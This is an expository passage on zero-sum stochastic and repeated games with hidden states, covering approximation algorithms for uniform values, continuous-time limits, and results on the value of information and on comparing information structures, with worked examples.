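Chatterjee and colleagues identify a class of games that avoids both problems by adapting a condition that Wolfgang Doeblin introduced for Markov chains. A hidden stochastic game satisfies their version if, for every ε > 0, there are a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 with the following property. For every pair of strategies, there is a belief b̄ such that, from any starting belief, the belief at stage m is within ε of b̄ with probability at least δ. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

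Every game of this kind has a uniform value, which is the same for all starting beliefs. If m and δ are computable from ε, an algorithm can approximate the value to any accuracy. Ziliotto's game fails the condition because players who start in one permanent state can never come to believe they are in the other.

The condition holds if every combination of signal and new state has positive probability, whatever the current state and moves. In a game without signals, it is enough that for each pair of moves some new state has positive probability from every current state. For example, suppose the next state is state 1 with probability at least 0.1, whatever the current state and moves. Each stage then shrinks the distance between any two beliefs by at least a tenth. Two players who start out certain of different states but see the same moves would have beliefs within 0.02 of each other after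 44 stages.

The algorithm replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite stochastic game:

1. Choose a whole number ω so large that (1 − δ²)^ω is at most ε, and divide play into blocks of at least ωm/ε stages.
2. Within each block, update the belief exactly. The finite game's state records the belief at the start of the block and all moves and signals since.
3. At the end of the block, round the belief to a grid point that rules out the same states.
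4. Compute the uniform value of this finite game with an existing algorithm for visible states.

Rounding errors could build up over thousands of blocks, even if rounding once may do little harm. The proof compares the original game with the finite one while the players use matching strategies in both. Every m stages, both beliefs have a probability of at least δ² of being close to the same b̄, and so to each other. After ω attempts, this has almost certainly happened. From then until the end of the block, the two games have nearly the same expected payoffs. The attempts take up only a small share of the block, so the average payoffs differ by at most a small multiple of ε.

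This proves that approximation is possible, but the algorithm can be impractical. In the example where each player has two moves, there are 4^44 possible sequences of moves over 44 stages, so the likeliest has probability at least 4^(−44). That bound is a safe general choice of δ, and with it the algorithm would need blocks of more than 10^50 stages.

Exact computation is impossible even in this class. The algorithm can find that the value lies within a millionth of 1/2, for instance, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is strictly greater than 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a game that satisfies a natural weaker condition on the belief updates but has no uniform value.

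### A limit that exists only in continuous time

Shortening the stages can change the long-run value, as it did in Game B, and can also create a limit where there was none. Novikov's model multiplies a stage's payoff weight and every probability of leaving a state by the stage's length, h. As h goes to 0, play approaches continuous time. If there are finitely many states and the players see the current one, the value for patient players is the same in continuous time as with stages of length 1.

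If the players do not see the state, the value with stages of length 1 can differ from the value with very short stages, even for a single decision-maker. In one of Novikov's examples, one move swaps two hidden states, and the other ends the game with a permanent payoff of −1 in state 1 and +1 in state 2. Let p_1 and p_2 be the initial probabilities of the two states. With stages of length 1, a patient decision-maker who thinks state 1 more likely swaps once and then ends the game, so her value is |p_1 − p_2|. With very short stages, repeated attempts to swap move her belief towards even odds but never past them, so her value is max(0, p_2 − p_1).

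Novikov's main example is a six-state game with the same structure as Ziliotto's, except that the payoffs on the two sides are −1 and +1. With stages of length 1, v_λ has no limit. Each time a player waits, the probability of danger either drops by a fixed proportion or returns to 1. After a long enough run of drops, quitting is almost safe, and patient players can wait for such a run. With very short stages, each wait changes the belief only slightly, and good and bad luck average out. The probability of danger then settles at 2/3 for Player 1 and 3/4 for Player 2, however long they wait.

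Both players therefore quit at those risks, and the waiting time becomes negligible as they grow more patient. If x is the value when Player 2 has just arrived on the +1 side and y the value when Player 1 has just arrived on the −1 side, then

x = 3/4 + y/4 and y = −2/3 + x/3.

The solution is x = 7/11 and y = −5/11, which are the limits Novikov proves for continuous time.

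## What knowing the state is worth

At p = 1/2, the long-run values of Games A, B and C are as follows.

| Who knows the state | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither player | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only Player 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Only Player 2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

If Player 2 does not know the state, Player 1's knowledge of it is worth the difference between the "only Player 1" and "neither" rows, which is cav u(p) − u(p). If Player 2 knows the state, it is worth the difference between the "both" and "only Player 2" rows. Her knowledge is worth 1/4 in Game A and nothing in Game B, whether or not Player 2 knows the state. In Game C it is worth 1 if he does not know the state and nothing if he does, because she gains that 1 by keeping him unsure which column to play.

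Knowing the state saves Player 2 nothing in Game A and 1/4 in Game B, whether or not Player 1 knows it. In Game C, it saves him 1 if Player 1 also knows the state and nothing if she doesn't.

### Private information cannot hurt

No player in the table loses by learning the state privately, and the same is true in every zero-sum game. Suppose Player 1 receives an extra signal before play and Player 2 sees only what he saw before. His strategies are then unchanged. She can ignore the signal and use any of her old strategies, which gives her the same payoff as before against each of his. The most she can guarantee therefore cannot fall.

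The argument works for every number of stages, every discount rate and the maxmin. It also works for the minmax, since Player 2's strategy now faces all of Player 1's old replies and some new ones. By symmetry, extra private information for Player 2 never raises the value.

A public announcement tells both players the state. If neither knew it before, the announcement helps Player 1 in Game A and hurts her in Game B. If Player 1 already knew it, only her opponent learns something new, so the announcement cannot help her, and it hurts her in Games B and C.

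More time to gather information can leave a decision-maker worse off. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) studies a single decision-maker who guesses the state of a Markov chain at each stage, learns whether she was right, and whose payoff depends only on the last guess. A later deadline never lowers her expected payoff if the chain starts from a stationary distribution, but it can otherwise. Suppose there are two states, the current one has probability 0.9 of being state 1, and the state persists with probability 0.7. She guesses right with probability 0.9 today but only 0.7 tomorrow, even though by then she knows today's state for certain. The observation helps her, but not enough to offset the chance that the state has changed. The model has no opponent, so it doesn't cover what she would reveal by acting on her information.

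In a repeated game, private knowledge of the state can be worth more when the state changes than when it is fixed. In Game B, Player 1's knowledge is worth nothing if the state is fixed, but 1/4 if chance redraws it after every stage.

### A market study

Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, works out what a firm should pay for a market study when its rival knows that it has bought one but not what it found. Firm 1 sets a high or low price for a new product, and Firm 2 sees that price before setting its own. Their profits add up to 6 in a bad market and 9 in a good one, so whatever one firm gains the other loses. Firm 1's profits are:

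| Firm 1's price, Firm 2's price | Bad market | Good market |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 5 | 5 |
| Low, high | 1 | 6 |
| High, low | 3 | 4 |
| High, high | 2 | 7 |

Suppose the two markets are equally likely. Without a study, Firm 1 expects 3.5 at either price, because Firm 2's best response is to set the opposite price. If both firms read the study, Firm 1 gets 2 in a bad market and 5 in a good one, which also averages 3.5, so a published study is worth nothing to Firm 1.

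A private study is worth 6/11, or about 0.55. Firm 1 sets a low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. Firm 2 then puts the probability of a bad market at 1/5 after a low price and 3/4 after a high one. At both beliefs, it is indifferent between its two prices. The value is cav u even though the firms play only once, because Firm 2 can learn from Firm 1's price before setting its own.

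Ponssard notes that Firm 1 would gain as much from a less accurate study that both firms read, provided the study left them with one of those same two beliefs. Firm 1 would not want to publish the accurate study because it would reveal too much.

### When being known to be informed does harm

The proof that private information cannot hurt fails when the players' interests are not opposed. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) gives an example credited to Bruno Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 announces a guess, and then Player 2 does. If the guesses agree, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

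If neither player has seen the card, Player 2 contradicts Player 1, and each expects $3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

Now suppose only Player 1 has seen the card, and Player 2 knows that she has. If there were any chance that he would contradict her, she would strictly prefer to tell the truth, and he would then do better to copy her. In equilibrium he therefore copies her, and each gets $2. Being known to be informed costs her $1. Ignoring the card doesn't help, because Player 2 can't see that she is ignoring it and still copies her guess. If she could look at the card secretly, he would contradict her and she would get $6.

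Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparing equilibria of two separate games in this way. He puts the informed and uninformed situations into one larger game and proves that the player with the finer information is then no worse off in equilibrium. In the card game, suppose Player 1 sees the card with probability r, and Player 2 doesn't know whether she has seen it. If r is below 1/3, Player 2 contradicts her, and she gets $6 when she has seen the card and $3 when she hasn't. If r is above 1/3, Player 2 copies her, and she gets $2 in both cases. Player 2's belief that she is likely to be informed harms her whether or not she has seen the card.

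*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of non-zero-sum games in which all players benefit from more information.

### Knowing part of the state

Player 1 may have only an unreliable signal about the state. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) extends the "cav u" theorem to this case by treating her signal as the state. The matrix for each signal is the average of the G_k, weighted by her belief after receiving that signal.

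Suppose two states are equally likely and her report is correct with probability r, where r is at least 1/2. She cannot move Player 2's belief outside the interval from 1 − r to r, since she is never more certain than that herself. The long-run value is the concavification of u on this interval:

- Game A: −r(1 − r)
- Game B: 1/4
- Game C: 4r − 2 for r up to 3/4, and 1 from there on.

In Game A, every improvement in the report's accuracy helps, but in Game C, a report that is right three times in four is worth as much as knowing the state, because a fully informed player playing the best lottery doesn't use the extra accuracy.

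A "garbling" of a signal is a new signal drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the old one. David Blackwell proved that, for a single decision-maker, signal A is at least as good as signal B in every problem exactly when B is a garbling of A. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove the same for the informed player in long repeated games. One direction follows immediately from Blackwell's theorem, because the repeated games include those in which Player 2's moves make no difference.

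The value of a signal follows fewer rules in a repeated game than in an individual decision. If a decision-maker knows whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, a test that tells 1 from 2 is worth the same to her whether or not she can also tell 3 from 4, since she never needs both distinctions at once. In a repeated game, Player 1's ability to tell apart the states in one pair affects what Player 2 infers from her moves in the other pair. Lehrer and Rosenberg consider information that tells Player 1 which cell of a partition of the states contains the true one. They prove that for any assignment of values to the partitions in which a finer partition never has a lower value, some repeated game has exactly those values, so there is no general law of diminishing returns.

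### Comparing information on both sides

When both players may have signals, we compare information structures, which are joint probability distributions of the state, Player 1's signal and Player 2's signal. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, showed that structure E is at least as good for Player 1 as structure F in every zero-sum game exactly when the two structures can be made identical by garbling Player 1's signal in E and Player 2's signal in F.

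The condition is sufficient because garbling her signal in E cannot help her, and garbling his signal in F cannot hurt her. If both garblings give the same result, E is at least as good for her as F.

When the players' signals are independent given the state, the condition splits into two. Player 1's signal in F must be a garbling of her signal in E, and Player 2's signal in E must be a garbling of his signal in F. In the table, "only Player 1" is therefore the best row for Player 1 and "only Player 2" is the worst. "Both" and "neither" are not comparable, as Games A and B show.

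Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2022), in *Value-based distance between information structures*, measure how much a change of structure can matter. Their distance between E and F is the largest difference in value over all finite zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. They prove that the most Player 1 can gain by moving from E to F is

min Σ |q_1E − Fq_2|.

Here q_1E is E with her signal garbled, and Fq_2 is F with his signal garbled. The sum is over all combinations of state and signals, and the minimum is over all pairs of garblings. The distance is the larger of this number and the corresponding number with E and F swapped. With finitely many signals, each number is the optimal value of a linear program, so a solver can find the distance without solving any games.

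If the prior is the same in both structures, the distance is at most 2(1 − max_k p_k), which is 1 for two equally likely states. Any two rows of the table are exactly 1 apart. For example, suppose Player 1 wins 1 for naming the state correctly and loses 1 otherwise. Knowing the state then raises her expected payoff from 0 to 1. Giving Player 2 the same task shows that his knowledge can also be worth 1. But no single game makes both players' knowledge worth 1, because the values under "only Player 1" and "only Player 2" would then differ by 2, and they can differ by at most 1.

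For payoffs in another range, the distance scales by half the width of the range. In Game C the payoffs run from −2 to 4, so changing the players' information can change its value by at most 3.

If only Player 1's information changes, and the players' signals are independent given the state in both structures, some decision problem that Player 1 faces alone attains the distance. For example, suppose she can get reports that are each correct with probability 0.9, independently given the state. The first is worth up to 0.8 to her, as in the naming game. A second adds at most 0.144, and it adds that much if she can also choose a safe payoff of 0.8. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that a signal's maximum worth cannot rise when the same player gets another signal that is independent of all the others given the state.

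By contrast, under a similar independence condition, the most that a signal can be worth to Player 1 never falls when Player 2 learns more. This theorem concerns the maximum over all games, so the worth of a signal can still fall in a particular game. In Game C, for example, the worth of Player 1's knowledge falls from 1 to 0.

Two signals that would reveal the state if combined can be worthless in a zero-sum game. Suppose two fair coins determine the state, which is 1 if they match and 2 if they differ, and each player sees one coin. If Player 1 ignores her coin and plays an optimal strategy for the average game, Player 2 learns nothing about the state from his coin, so she secures u(1/2). Player 2 can hold her to u(1/2) in the same way. Players with a common interest could share their signals, but here neither player wants to help the other.

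In *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2010) characterize the functions that can describe the value of information when two players each learn about their own part of the state. Under every such function, each player gains from knowing more, and the function is concave on the space of conditional probabilities. Conversely, any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game.

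### What the distance implies for long games

A T-stage game is a finite zero-sum game in which the moves are complete plans, so the distance limits the change in v_T for every T. For example, the distance between a 90% accurate report and the truth is 0.2. The payoffs in Game A have a range of 1, so replacing the report with the truth changes the game's value by at most 0.1 for any T. The long-run value changes by 0.09.

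Gensbittel, Peski and Renault (*The Large Space of Information Structures*, 2019) also show that Player 1 can take an optimal strategy for one information structure and use it in another at distance d. She garbles her signal once, using the garbling from the linear program, and then plays as if the garbled signal were the real one. She loses at most 2d compared with the best strategy for the structure she is actually in.

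These bounds apply only to differences in what the players learn before play. Slightly informative signals can add up to a great deal when they arrive after every stage, as the unreliable reports of Player 1's row do in Game B.

The bounds also show that the value of a zero-sum game is nearly the same when both players are almost certain of the state as when the state is common knowledge. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ε, each player's signal leads them to assign probability at least 1 − ε to one state. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the distance from common knowledge is at most 20ε. If each player has a private report that is 99.9% accurate and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the value is within 0.02 of Σ_k p_k val(G_k), however long the game. In coordination games, by contrast, small doubts about what the other player knows can change the outcome completely.

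But players' beliefs about each other's beliefs can still affect the value when the signals are complicated enough. Gensbittel and colleagues construct a long random sequence of numbers whose first entry determines the odds of the state. Player 1 sees the odd-numbered entries and Player 2 the even-numbered ones. After the first two entries, each player learns nothing new about the state from further entries, only about what the other has seen. Yet however many entries the players have already seen, there is a game whose value changes by at least a fixed amount when they see more. The proof gives only 2 × 10^(−17) for this amount, though the true figure is probably much larger.

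This answers a question that Jean-François Mertens posed in 1986. It also means that a common method of proving that long-run values exist cannot work for all information structures at once. The method's first step is to show that the values for all lengths or discount rates vary with the players' information in a uniformly continuous way. This step still works if the players always have the same information, if one always knows everything the other has seen, or if their signals are independent given the state. Even then, it shows only that the values converge along some sequence of discount rates. In Ziliotto's game, for example, the players share all their information, but v_λ still oscillates.

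### What the players must know about each other's knowledge

All these comparisons assume that both players know the information structure, but not each other's signals. For example, in the "only Player 1" row, Player 2 knows that Player 1 has learned the state. Lehrer and Rosenberg also assume that Player 2 knows how accurate Player 1's report is.

If he wrongly believes that nobody knows the state and plays an optimal strategy for the average game at every stage, she can choose the better row in each state and get as much as if he could not see her moves. That is 1/4 more than the table's figure for Game B and 1 more than its figure for Game C. The advantage lasts until he suspects that she knows the state and changes his strategy.

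Player 1 can also be wrong about what Player 2 knows. Gensbittel and colleagues give a one-stage game with equally likely matrices

state 1: [0 0; −3/5 1], state 2: [1 −3/5; 0 0].

If only Player 1 knows the state, she should play Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2, which secures 1/5. If both players know it, Player 1 should play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, which secures 0. If she used the first plan here, Player 2 would pick the column where she loses 3/5.

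If both players agree on the odds, doubt about who knows what can be handled by making it part of the information structure. In Game C, suppose Player 1 learns the state with probability 1/2, and Player 2 never finds out whether she did. Player 1 plays Top for ever if she learns the state is 1, Bottom for ever if she learns it is 2, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose one of the two. She then plays Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, the same lottery as before, so she still secures 1.
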